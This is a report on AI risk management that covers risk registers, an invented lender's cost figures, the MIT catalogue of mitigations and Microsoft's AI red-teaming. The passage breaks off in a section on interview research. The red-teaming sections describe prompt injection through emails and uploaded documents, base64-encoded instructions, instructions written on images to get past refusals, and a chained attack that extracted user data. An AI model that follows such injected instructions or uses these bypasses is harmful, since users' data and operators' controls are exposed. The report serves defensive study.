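# Matching AI risks to safeguards: how organisations choose red teaming, adversarial defences, bias mitigation and uncertainty quantification, and how adoption is measured

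## How a risk is matched to a measure

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, deciding which harms matter most and choosing what to do about each. Companies that build AI do this, as do banks, hospitals and city governments that only use it. Much of the method is older than AI and comes from cybersecurity and from industries where accidents kill people, but many of the measures are newer. A bank has long known how to insure a building or lock a server room, but it needs other measures for a chatbot that gives a wrong answer one time in fifty or follows instructions hidden in a document.

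Four safeguards come up often: red teaming, defences against adversarial attacks, bias mitigation and uncertainty quantification. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) asked companies about all four in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, a survey by Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture. The four serve different purposes, so a company that chooses one without a particular risk in mind can easily spend money on the wrong one.

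### Risk, expected loss and residual risk

An AI risk is the possibility of a harmful event arising from the development, deployment or use of an AI system. A mitigation, or measure, is an action that lowers the likelihood or the impact of a risk. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) use definitions very close to these in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a catalogue of published measures. If an AI system gives customers wrong answers, for example, the company can make those answers rarer or reduce the harm each one causes, for instance by correcting it before the customer acts on it.

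Likelihood and impact together give the size of a risk. The definitions of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combine the probability of harm with its severity. To put a number on the combination, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, multiply the total loss if the event happens by the probability that it will happen. Their guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For an event that can happen many times a year, the same multiplication gives an expected loss:

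expected loss per year = occasions per year × probability of harm on each occasion × cost of each harm

An expected loss is an average, so a thousand small losses and one ruinous loss can give the same figure. Quinn and colleagues therefore also show a curve of how likely losses of each size are. Their imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. A company with no usable numbers can use words such as low, moderate and high instead.

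Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures are in place. It is rarely zero, so a company has to decide in advance how much to accept. If the risk is already small enough, the company can accept it and keep monitoring it. Otherwise it can mitigate the risk, transfer part of it (by buying insurance, for example) or avoid it by not running the system. Quinn and colleagues point out that transfer has limits, because an insurer can refund money but cannot restore customers' trust.

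Companies record these decisions in a risk register, which lists each identified risk, the person accountable for it (its owner), the chosen measures and the remaining risk. Wording the entry takes the most skill. Quinn and colleagues complain of people who write "I'm worried about floods", which nobody can analyse, when they mean that a storm surge could flood the data centre, ruin the file servers and stop trading. "Bias" and "hallucination" are vague in the same way. No one can tell which measure would help until somebody writes down who does what to whom and what harm results.

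### Who can apply a measure, and to what

An AI model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that uses them. An AI system is the model plus everything around it, including at least an interface for inputs and outputs. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose this division in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing definitions that often blur it. Under a recital of the AI Act in *AI Act Documents*, a model similarly needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission says that an AI agent, a program in which a model can take actions as well as answer, will usually count as a system by that test.

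The distinction between model and application matters because a fault can lie in either. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developers of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train it, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The model itself may still have retained what it learned from that data.

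The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term it also applies to makers of systems. One company can be both developer and deployer. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, notes that developers often do not know how a system will be used, while deployers may overlook risks that their own use creates. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot change its parameters, but it can rewrite the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what the system can reach, or send cases to a person.

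All of these are system-level measures: they apply to a particular AI system. Organisational measures, such as a policy, a committee or a training course, apply to the whole company. They matter mostly because of their effects on individual systems. For example, a rule that every customer-facing chatbot must pass a fairness test doesn't protect anyone until somebody runs the test and acts on the result.

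### Four measures and what each acts on

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find weaknesses before others do. Testers may work on the bare model or on the finished system with its documents and tools attached. Testing the finished system can expose faults that testing the bare model cannot. Red teaming only finds problems, so its value depends on the fixes that follow. Buyers should also ask what a supplier means by the term, since Saeri and colleagues found that it is widely used, but that different people use it for different actions.

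Adversarial defences aim to prevent harm from adversarial attacks, which are inputs or changes to data designed to make an AI system misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the OECD summarises, includes tampering with training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model processes so that it follows them instead of the user's. NIST (2026) has released a new draft on attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. Defenders can train the model to resist attacks, screen its inputs, check its outputs or limit what it can do. They usually measure success by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

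Bias mitigation is also preventive, but it addresses a risk that can arise without an attacker. It changes data, training or outputs to reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups. Someone must first measure how treatment differs between groups and decide which differences are unjustified, because software cannot settle that question.

A company uses uncertainty quantification to estimate how likely a model's output is to be wrong. The estimate does not change the model's error rate, but it lets the company set a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer or a person takes over. Estimates are most useful when they are well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are right.

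Risks and measures seldom match one to one. Quinn and colleagues give the example of weak passwords that could expose customers' financial data. The organisation in their example posts warnings to deter intruders, requires a second proof of identity to keep them out, monitors access logs to detect them, and encrypts the database in case they get in. A single measure can also address several risks, as when one red-team exercise reveals data leaks, wrong answers and unequal treatment. Measures can also create new risks. For example, requiring a second proof of identity can slow staff down.

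### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender runs a customer chatbot on a rented model. The chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year, and 2% of them contain an error that costs the lender an average of £50 in refunds and staff time. That makes 2,000 errors and an expected loss of £100,000 a year.

The lender considers passing the 10% of conversations with the lowest confidence scores to staff. Handling these 10,000 conversations costs £30,000, at £3 each. They contain 60% of the errors, or 1,200, and if staff correct every one, the lender avoids £60,000 of losses, a net gain of £30,000. The other 800 errors still reach customers and cause £40,000 of losses.

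Whether the review saves money depends on the confidence score. If staff reviewed a random 10% of conversations, they would see about 10% of the errors, and the lender would spend £30,000 to save £10,000. To break even, the tenth selected by the score must contain at least 30% of the errors. Reviewing a second tenth is harder to justify, because it would cost another £30,000 and staff would have to find 600 of the 800 remaining errors to break even. The lender might reasonably review only the first tenth and accept the remaining errors.

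Two more risks belong in the register. Applicants upload documents for the chatbot to read, and someone could hide instructions in one that make the chatbot disclose another customer's details. The lender guesses that there would be 40 attempts a year and that, if it does nothing, all would succeed and each would cost it £1,000. The chatbot may also put off eligible applicants from some groups, perhaps because it responds poorly to the way they write. The lender guesses that it loses 500 such applicants a year, and £40 of profit on each, and that comparing outcomes by group and correcting the chatbot would halve the number.

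| Risk | Expected loss per year | Measure | Cost of measure | Residual loss | Net gain | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer | £100,000 | Uncertainty quantification; staff take the least confident 10% | £30,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 | Head of customer service |
| Hidden instructions in an uploaded document make the chatbot disclose customer data | £40,000 | Defence against prompt injection, with a 1% attack success rate in tests | £5,000 | £400 | £34,600 | Head of security |
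| Chatbot puts off eligible applicants from some groups | £20,000 | Bias mitigation: comparison by group, then correction | £12,000 | £10,000 | –£2,000 | Head of lending |

The rows affect one another. If the model is less confident with people who write in a second language, the first measure sends more of them to a queue. This may drive away the applicants in the third row, or it may help them if the staff are good. A red-team exercise would serve all three rows, so entering its whole cost in any one of them will make it look like poor value there.

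### Where the arithmetic fails

The second row of the table looks the best but is the least reliable, because its residual loss depends on a 1% attack success rate that the lender measured using a fixed list of known attacks. Real attackers try something else when an attack fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that, for two defences that work through the wording of the prompt, attack success rates were as low as 1% on fixed attacks but above 95% once the attacks adapted to the defence. At a 95% success rate, the lender's residual loss would be £38,000, so it would have spent £5,000 to reduce its losses by £2,000. Some defences are more robust. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check of the model's outputs in ordinary program code let through no secrets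 in 15,000 attacks. The lender should therefore check how a success rate was obtained before entering it in the register. The number of attempts is also unstable, because word of a working attack attracts more attackers.

The multiplication in the third row is correct, but the answer is wrong because it counts only the lender's money. If each of the 500 applicants who give up borrows elsewhere and pays £300 more, together they lose £150,000 a year, none of which appears in the lender's accounts. On its own books, the lender spends £12,000 on bias mitigation to save £10,000, so a strict reader of the register would reject the measure. When the applicants' losses are included, the same £12,000 saves £85,000. NIST makes the general point that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, and that the people harmed are not always users. Looking beyond cash does not solve the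 problem. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on stating technology risks, including AI risks, in financial, mission and reputational terms, but those are all still the organisation's own finances, mission and reputation. The applicants' losses will appear in the register only if someone adds a column for them or a law turns them into the lender's costs.

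Quinn and colleagues say likelihood is often difficult to estimate and warn of overconfidence, including unreasonably low estimates of a threat. Estimating it is even harder for AI. NIST points to the lack of agreed, reliable metrics and to the difference between what a laboratory measures and what happens in use. Small errors in the inputs can change a decision. If the lender's true error rate is 1% instead of 2%, the staff review saves only the £30,000 it costs. At 4%, the net gain is £90,000.

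The lender can check that error rate. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 20 errors, the true rate probably lies between about 1.1% and 2.9%, which suggests that the review is worth having. At £3 a conversation, the check costs £3,000. The lender has no equivalent check for hidden instructions, because the attempts in last year's logs came from people who had not yet faced this year's defence.

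## Choosing from 831 published measures: the MIT catalogue

The invented lender chose one measure for each of its three risks without considering the many alternatives. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. These include the International AI Safety Report, a UK government paper on the most advanced AI, a draft EU code of practice and a Californian bill that never became law. The researchers chose documents that were already widely discussed, included only English texts and did not search systematically, so the catalogue covers well-known advice and probably misses much of the rest.

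### How the researchers built it

The team recorded a name and description for each measure and kept only those that met their definition of a mitigation. They first grouped the measures from four documents, then sorted the rest into those groups, revising the groups when a measure did not fit. After three rounds they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which held 815 of the 831 measures. The other 16 include "avoiding hype" and several versions of "safety culture", which is hard to assign to anyone as a specific task.

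The MIT catalogue groups measures by a mixture of the stage in a system's life and whether they act on technology or on people. This covered more measures than the other arrangements tried, including grouping by the risk each measure addresses. The choice is reasonable, but the headings describe kinds of action, so someone who starts with a risk cannot look it up.

The team had also planned to use language models for much of the extraction. In the first version of the catalogue, from July 2025, Saeri and colleagues report that the models they tried (Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3) missed some measures, merged others and invented a few. They noticed this partway through and checked every entry against the documents by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting where a measure belonged, though a person reviewed each suggestion. These models are now well over a year old,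 so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. A company that uses a model to build its own list should still check it against the documents, because an invented measure can look as plausible as a real one.

### What the catalogue contains

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57) |
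| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | – |

Testing and auditing has more entries than the whole technical category. Model alignment, which covers methods of making a model follow human values and intentions, has nine entries. Saeri and colleagues highlighted that low number in their first version because they consider alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophes.

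The totals partly reflect how finely each document divides its advice. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, supplies 203 measures and the UK government paper supplies 170, so these two documents account for 45% of the catalogue. The International AI Safety Report supplies 26. If NIST had written the same advice in longer items, several of the totals would be smaller.

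Some headings are also very broad. Risk management, for example, covers hazard analysis, reviews of a laboratory's safety framework and the checks a company makes before buying a generative AI system. The team warns that an organisation could do almost anything that identifies or evaluates a risk and claim to be practising risk management. They cite a 2023 survey of experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest rate for any practice in the survey.

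Of the four safeguards in this report, red teaming and adversarial defences are easy to find in the MIT database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the web page that presents the database, lists red teaming as an example of testing and auditing, and lists adversarial training and filters on inputs and outputs under model safety engineering. Bias mitigation and uncertainty quantification don't appear in the subcategory names or in the page's examples. Going by the definitions, comparing outcomes between groups would count as testing, and changing training data would count as data governance. Passing doubtful answers to staff could fit under several headings. The lender would do better to search the database by keyword than to browse it by heading.

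### From a risk to a measure

Saeri and colleagues checked whether each document connects its measures to risks. Seven do so explicitly. Two do so implicitly; for example, the UK paper names a measure "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities". The other four make no connection.

The seven documents that explicitly link measures to risks supply 539 of the 831 measures, or 65%. The researchers coded whole documents rather than individual measures, so at most 65% of measures could have an explicit link, and the true share may be well below that. They say that many measures do not specify a risk, which makes them harder to choose and evaluate, and they call mapping measures to risks a critical next step.

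The most direct links come from one of the 13 documents, Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), which pairs sources of risk with measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reproduces some of the pairs, including adversarial training for adversarial examples and data cleaning for poisoned data used in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). These pairs give a security team a starting point, but they include no estimate of how far the attack success rate would fall.

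Two other documents with explicit links differ greatly in size. *The Unified Control Framework* (2025), by Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman of the AI governance company Credo AI, aims to give companies one set of controls in place of many overlapping frameworks and laws. It has 50 risk scenarios and 42 controls, according to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), so if every scenario has a control, some controls must cover more than one. NIST's Profile has almost five times as many measures as the framework has controls.

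The two also divide up the risks differently. The Unified Control Framework lists the risk that an AI system pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, and the matching control is to set up a system for validating the AI's alignment. NIST's Profile sorts risks under 12 headings, such as data privacy, harmful bias and "confabulation" (confidently stated errors), but has no heading for conflicting goals. A company that worked only from the Profile could fill in every heading without considering that risk. The Profile's headings are a better fit for the lender, which is worried about wrong answers, leaked data and unequal treatment.

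Narrower guides may serve a deployer better than either. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a report from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, that starts from 135 real incidents involving chatbots and links the risks to mitigations. *LLM Bias*, a UK government guide, provides a three-step matrix for finding the base level of risk, checking for anything that should raise it, and applying the resulting requirements.

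MIT already has the list of risks that a general map from risks to mitigations would need. Its AI Risk Repository holds more than 1,700 risks from the literature, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. In April 2026, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery released a tool, described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), that shows the risks, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. Readers have to draw the connections themselves. Michaels was still only exploring a systematic link from the risks to the mitigations, nine months after MIT had called for one in the first version of its mitigation catalogue.

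### Recording the choice

Whatever the lender chooses, it needs a record that someone else can check. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is accountable. Mapping means describing the system, its setting and the people it could harm. Measuring means assessing the risks with tests or other evidence. Managing means ranking the risks, choosing responses and following up. In the lender's register, the owner column falls under "govern", the 2% error rate under "measure" and the decision to use staff review under "manage".

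ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is closer to an audit checklist. An organisation that wants certification writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding each control in the standard's annex. A lender that rents its model might exclude a control on acquiring training data, but it would have to explain why in writing, and an auditor could disagree. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 36% of surveyed organisations name this standard as an influence on their practice and 33% name NIST's framework.

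Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a chatbot that scores applicants would be covered, but one that only answers questions probably would not. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, test the system and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Because fundamental rights are included, the provider must consider harm to applicants, whose losses did not appear in the lender's own accounts.

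The date Article 9 takes effect needs checking before anyone plans around it. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) uses a deferred AI Act deadline as its example of a change that should not force a company to rebuild its records. It proposes a single set of controls, each linked to the matching ISO clause, NIST subcategory and article of the Act. The company would still record a separate risk verdict under each of the three, so that a good test result could not quietly override a legal classification as high-risk. That seems wise, since the three assess different things.

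This paperwork doesn't prove that anyone carries out the measures. *The Authority Resolution Framework* points out that a control can be mapped to the right regulation and still go unenforced, and that Eisenberg and colleagues place independent verification outside the scope of their framework. The paper promotes its own remedy, but the weakness is real. For example, the lender's register could keep assigning the least confident 10% of conversations to staff for years after the lender cut the team that read them.

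### When one measure weakens another

A measure in one row of the lender's register can affect the other rows. Stanford HAI reviews three studies relevant to these side effects.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face images and tried to improve one property at a time. To improve privacy, they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training to prevent anyone from identifying an individual's data from the model. This improved privacy on all four sets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, with accuracy falling by up to 33 percentage points. Training for fairness improved fairness only on the set with the greatest demographic imbalance, and it reduced explainability and robustness on all four.

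Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied institutions that train a shared model without exchanging their data. In a test on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, adding more noise to strengthen privacy cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. The noise did more harm at hospitals with little data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%, than at large ones. Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness steadier but needed two to three times the computing power, so the conflict between privacy and fairness depended partly on computing resources.

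The remaining study is weaker evidence for a trade-off. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models and found that different models led on different properties. For example, GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, and Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxic output. A buyer therefore cannot pick a model on one score. But the researchers compared the models without changing them, so their results do not show that improving one property of a model damages another.

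Stanford HAI somewhat overstates its evidence when it says that techniques for improving one property "consistently degraded others". In the face-image study, training on more varied images made the models more robust, accurate and explainable, but slightly reduced privacy and fairness. The studies also cover particular tasks and mostly methods that only a developer can use. They did not test measures a deployer would use, such as filtering documents or sending cases to staff. The lender can check the effects of those measures with little effort by repeating its comparison between groups whenever it adds one for another purpose.

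### What a count of mentions leaves out

The catalogue can help the lender fill only one column of its register, the one for the measure. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions, and they warn that frequent mention does not imply importance or wide adoption. Staged deployment, in which a company releases a system to a few users before the rest, has only eight entries but may be among the lender's cheapest options.

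The 13 documents also concentrate on organisations that build or deploy the most capable general-purpose models. Advice to track copies of a model's parameters, for example, helps a developer but not a company that rents the model. The researchers acknowledge that buyers, users and affected people received less attention.

Organisations' responses to AI incidents provide a rough check on the catalogue's coverage. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public collections of AI incidents and sorted the reported responses using MIT's categories. They could classify 6,893 of the entries, but only after adding four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. The subcategories they added account for 37% to 42% of the labels,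 depending on the collection.

Much of this seemingly large gap in the catalogue comes from a difference in purpose. A lawsuit is something that happens to a company, and denial doesn't reduce risk; Popchanovska and colleagues argue that it can prolong the harm. Corrections and restrictions are more significant additions, since a deployer can plan for them in advance. The researchers used a language model to extract the responses, the kind of work that the MIT team ended up redoing by hand. They recorded what the press reported, which may be only a promise, and did not check whether anyone kept it or whether it helped.

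The evidence on residual risk is mostly opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes from 24 risks, assuming "pragmatic mitigations" were in place. They put all 24 above 5%, and five above 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power. These estimates are for society as a whole, so the lender can't put them in its risk register, but they suggest the experts expect considerable risk to remain with current measures in place.

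### From a named risk to a graded test

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and criticises almost all of them for only listing risks. It mentions IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which arranges risks by life-cycle stage and comes with software for finding related resources. A company can use the Atlas to find an agreed name for a problem, such as "revealing personal information in output". Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Eticas, want to quantify risks as well as name them.

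They demonstrate this with the same risk, which they match to entries in seven frameworks, including the Atlas, NIST's Profile and the AI Act, so that one test can serve as evidence under all of them. The test puts people's email addresses in the text a model is working from and counts how often the model reveals them. GPT-4-0314 revealed none when it was given no examples of a model disclosing an address. It revealed them in 51% of trials after one such example and in 84% after three. Eticas converts each rate to a severity score from 0 to 5 and uses the worst score, which gives a grade of E, the lowest.

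Taking the worst result is deliberate, because the average of the three rates, 45%, would hide both the perfect score without examples and the sharp decline with them. The thresholds also depend on how the data leaks. Severity 5 begins at a rate of 60% when a user has put the data into the conversation, but at 30% when the model repeats personal data from its training, because the people concerned do not know they are exposed.

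The demonstration is less of an audit than it appears, because its rates are published benchmark results for a model from March 2023, not measurements of a system in use, and Eticas describes the thresholds as a first attempt. Eticas has disclosed only the thresholds for this example and keeps the rest for its own practice, so outsiders cannot check how it would grade most of the other risks in its taxonomy.

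Eticas also stops at the grade and doesn't recommend a measure. But a company could run the same test before and after adding a measure, and the difference would be an estimate of effectiveness, which the MIT catalogue lacks. The company should keep the raw rates for this comparison, because a filter that cut disclosure in the hardest test from 84% to 61% would prevent more than a quarter of the leaks, but the system would still get an E.

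## Red teaming at Microsoft

The Eticas test measures whether a model reveals email addresses, a failure that people had already anticipated. Companies also need to find failures that nobody has anticipated, which is the main use of red teaming. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security vulnerabilities and ways to fool older kinds of AI model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tests generative AI and what it has learned.

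### What the term covers

Red teaming began in the military. By the 1960s, the US armed forces had a "red team" that imitated the Soviet Union and a "blue team" that represented their own side. In computer security, the red team attacks a system that the blue team defends. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that AI researchers now use the term for very different kinds of work. They sorted 104 papers on red teaming and closely related attacks. In 20, people wrote and judged the tests by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI models. In another 14, a program kept altering a prompt until the model failed, and in 28 the researchers attacked a particular part of the model or its training.

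Microsoft's team simulates realistic attacks on complete products and also acts as ordinary users who run into failures by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish this from benchmarking, in which testers give several models the same prompts and compare the scores. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but they measure only harms that have already been defined. Red teaming can uncover new kinds of harm and harms specific to one product, but it takes much more human effort.

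The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Microsoft reviewed far more generative AI products and features before release, nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Up to late 2024, the team's operations had covered only slightly more than one product each on average, so it probably did not test most of those 2,500. The team concentrates on new and high-impact technology, while product teams also make their own assessments.

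### The threat model and two cases

A threat model describes who could cause harm through a system, and how. Microsoft's has five main parts:

- The **system** is the model or application under test.
- The **actor** is the person the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user.
- The **technique** is the method the actor uses. The team also records the stage of the attack it belongs to (the tactic) and the exact steps needed to repeat it (the procedure).
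- The **weakness** is the fault that makes the failure possible.
- The **impact** is the harm that follows.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions to show the user a malicious link. The attack exploits a weakness in language models, which often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are reading. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. Recording the weakness and the impact separately is useful because one weakness can lead to several harms, and blocking a single malicious link would leave the weakness in place.

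Two of the team's case studies show how far the same five parts can stretch.

| Part | Video-processing application | Chatbot talking to a user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | Application that uses generative AI to process video | Chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | Attacker | Someone who is grieving, depressed or thinking of self-harm |
| Technique | Uploading a malicious video file | Role-play over several turns of conversation |
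| Weakness | Outdated video software | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Attacker gains access that the system should not allow | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

In the video case, the testers scanned the services behind the application and found an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. They then wrote a malicious playlist file. Playlist files tell software where to fetch the pieces of a video, so a malicious one can make the server send requests to internal addresses that an outsider cannot reach directly. A flaw that allows this is called server-side request forgery. The testers watched the server's responses for details of internal resources.

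The application's team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The update fixed the known vulnerability, and the isolation limits what an attacker could do with any future one. The vulnerability was in FFmpeg rather than the AI model, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

In the other case, the testers played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. The team files this scenario under the tactic "defense evasion", a security label that fits poorly because these users are asking for help, not attacking anything. Testers can check whether a server reveals an internal address, but it is harder to judge whether a clumsy reply to a grieving person is harmless or very damaging.

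Microsoft was therefore working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testers, with scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms graded by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how the chatbots performed or whether anyone changed them. Microsoft has since adopted a policy on sensitive conversations. It requires measures to stop systems from behaving as if they were human, and limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement.

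### Testing whole systems

The team starts with the harm that a product could cause and works backwards to how someone might cause it. The potential harm depends heavily on where the model is used. The same model can do much more damage summarising patient records in a hospital than helping people write stories. The possible attacks also depend on what the model can do. Larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. A small model may not understand the encoding, and if it doesn't, testing for this attack would waste time.

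Much academic research concerns attacks that use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not allow. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well or better. For example, one model that accepted pictures and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image.

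Some attacks work only on the whole system. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of internal functions in the product's code. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, so that it wrote a script calling those functions. Running the script let them extract private user data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for neglecting such chained attacks and concentrating on technical faults in models.

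### What automation adds and where people are needed

The team built an open-source tool called PyRIT to automate some of its work. PyRIT supplies prompts, rewrites them (in base64, for example), runs attacks that adapt over several turns and scores the replies. Testers can use it to test more widely and to repeat a test many times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times. The prompts described scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, and people then labelled the gender of each figure.

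AI models can score replies for simple properties, such as whether they contain hate speech or explicit sexual content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the models less reliable at scoring replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has had to bring in specialists. Microsoft's researchers have since found serious gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of tests in which one model judges another. For Copilot Health, a product that answers health questions, Microsoft combined automated tests with red teaming and evaluations by more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries.

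Language and culture also call for human judgement. The team tested Microsoft's multilingual Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. All four languages have plenty of training data, though, so the result may not hold for languages with less. Translating a prompt also doesn't show whether people in another country would consider the reply harmful.

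### Why the work is never finished

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that, if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Training can make a harmful output rarer and harder to obtain but cannot rule it out. The team therefore aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

Developers pursue this goal through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which the team calls break-fix cycles. Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 models. One round is seldom enough, because a repair can create a new risk and new capabilities bring new attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that layered defences will largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory fault that was common in software in the early 2000s. That would depend on someone fixing what the red team reports.

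### From a finding to a fix

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks. Product teams are responsible for developing the fixes and have the resources to do so. This keeps the testers independent of the fixes, but the people who develop them also have a product to launch.

Microsoft followed this process for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings on a user's behalf. Because Cowork can act, it needed a "Sensitive Use" review, which Microsoft requires for AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The reviewers and the red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions, harmful content and inaccurate work. The product team then ran its own tests for those risks and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must now ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited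 group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no figures or baseline for comparison. The team that built Cowork also ran the tests. Outsiders know who looked for the problems and who fixed them, but have little evidence of how well the fixes work.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out clearer responsibilities for the company's most capable models. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside testers. Assessments from before and after safeguards are applied go to the company's own executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision on release. Microsoft must retest the model, and must pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk far enough. But the framework covers only large-scale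 dangers, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, so it would not apply to the video fault or the chatbot for distressed users.

For other products, Microsoft has tried to make retesting routine. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) acknowledges that red-team lessons tend to stay in individual reports and that most teams check their fixes by hand. To address this, Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool it had already used internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. An engineer uses it to turn a red-team finding into a test that runs whenever someone changes the software. A failed test can block the change.

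The engineer also has to choose a pass mark. Because agents behave differently from run to run, Microsoft gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. For the invented lender, whose chatbot faces 40 attempts a year to extract customer data at £1,000 each, that standard would allow up to eight successful attempts and £8,000 of losses a year, compared with the £400 assumed in its register. Setting a pass mark means deciding how much residual risk to accept, so the owner of the risk should set it together with the engineer who writes the test.

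### What gets in the way

Microsoft's documents describe how findings should move through a company. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what happens in practice, including in-house and contract testers, engineers who also did red teaming, a product manager and university researchers. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through participants' contacts. They used two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

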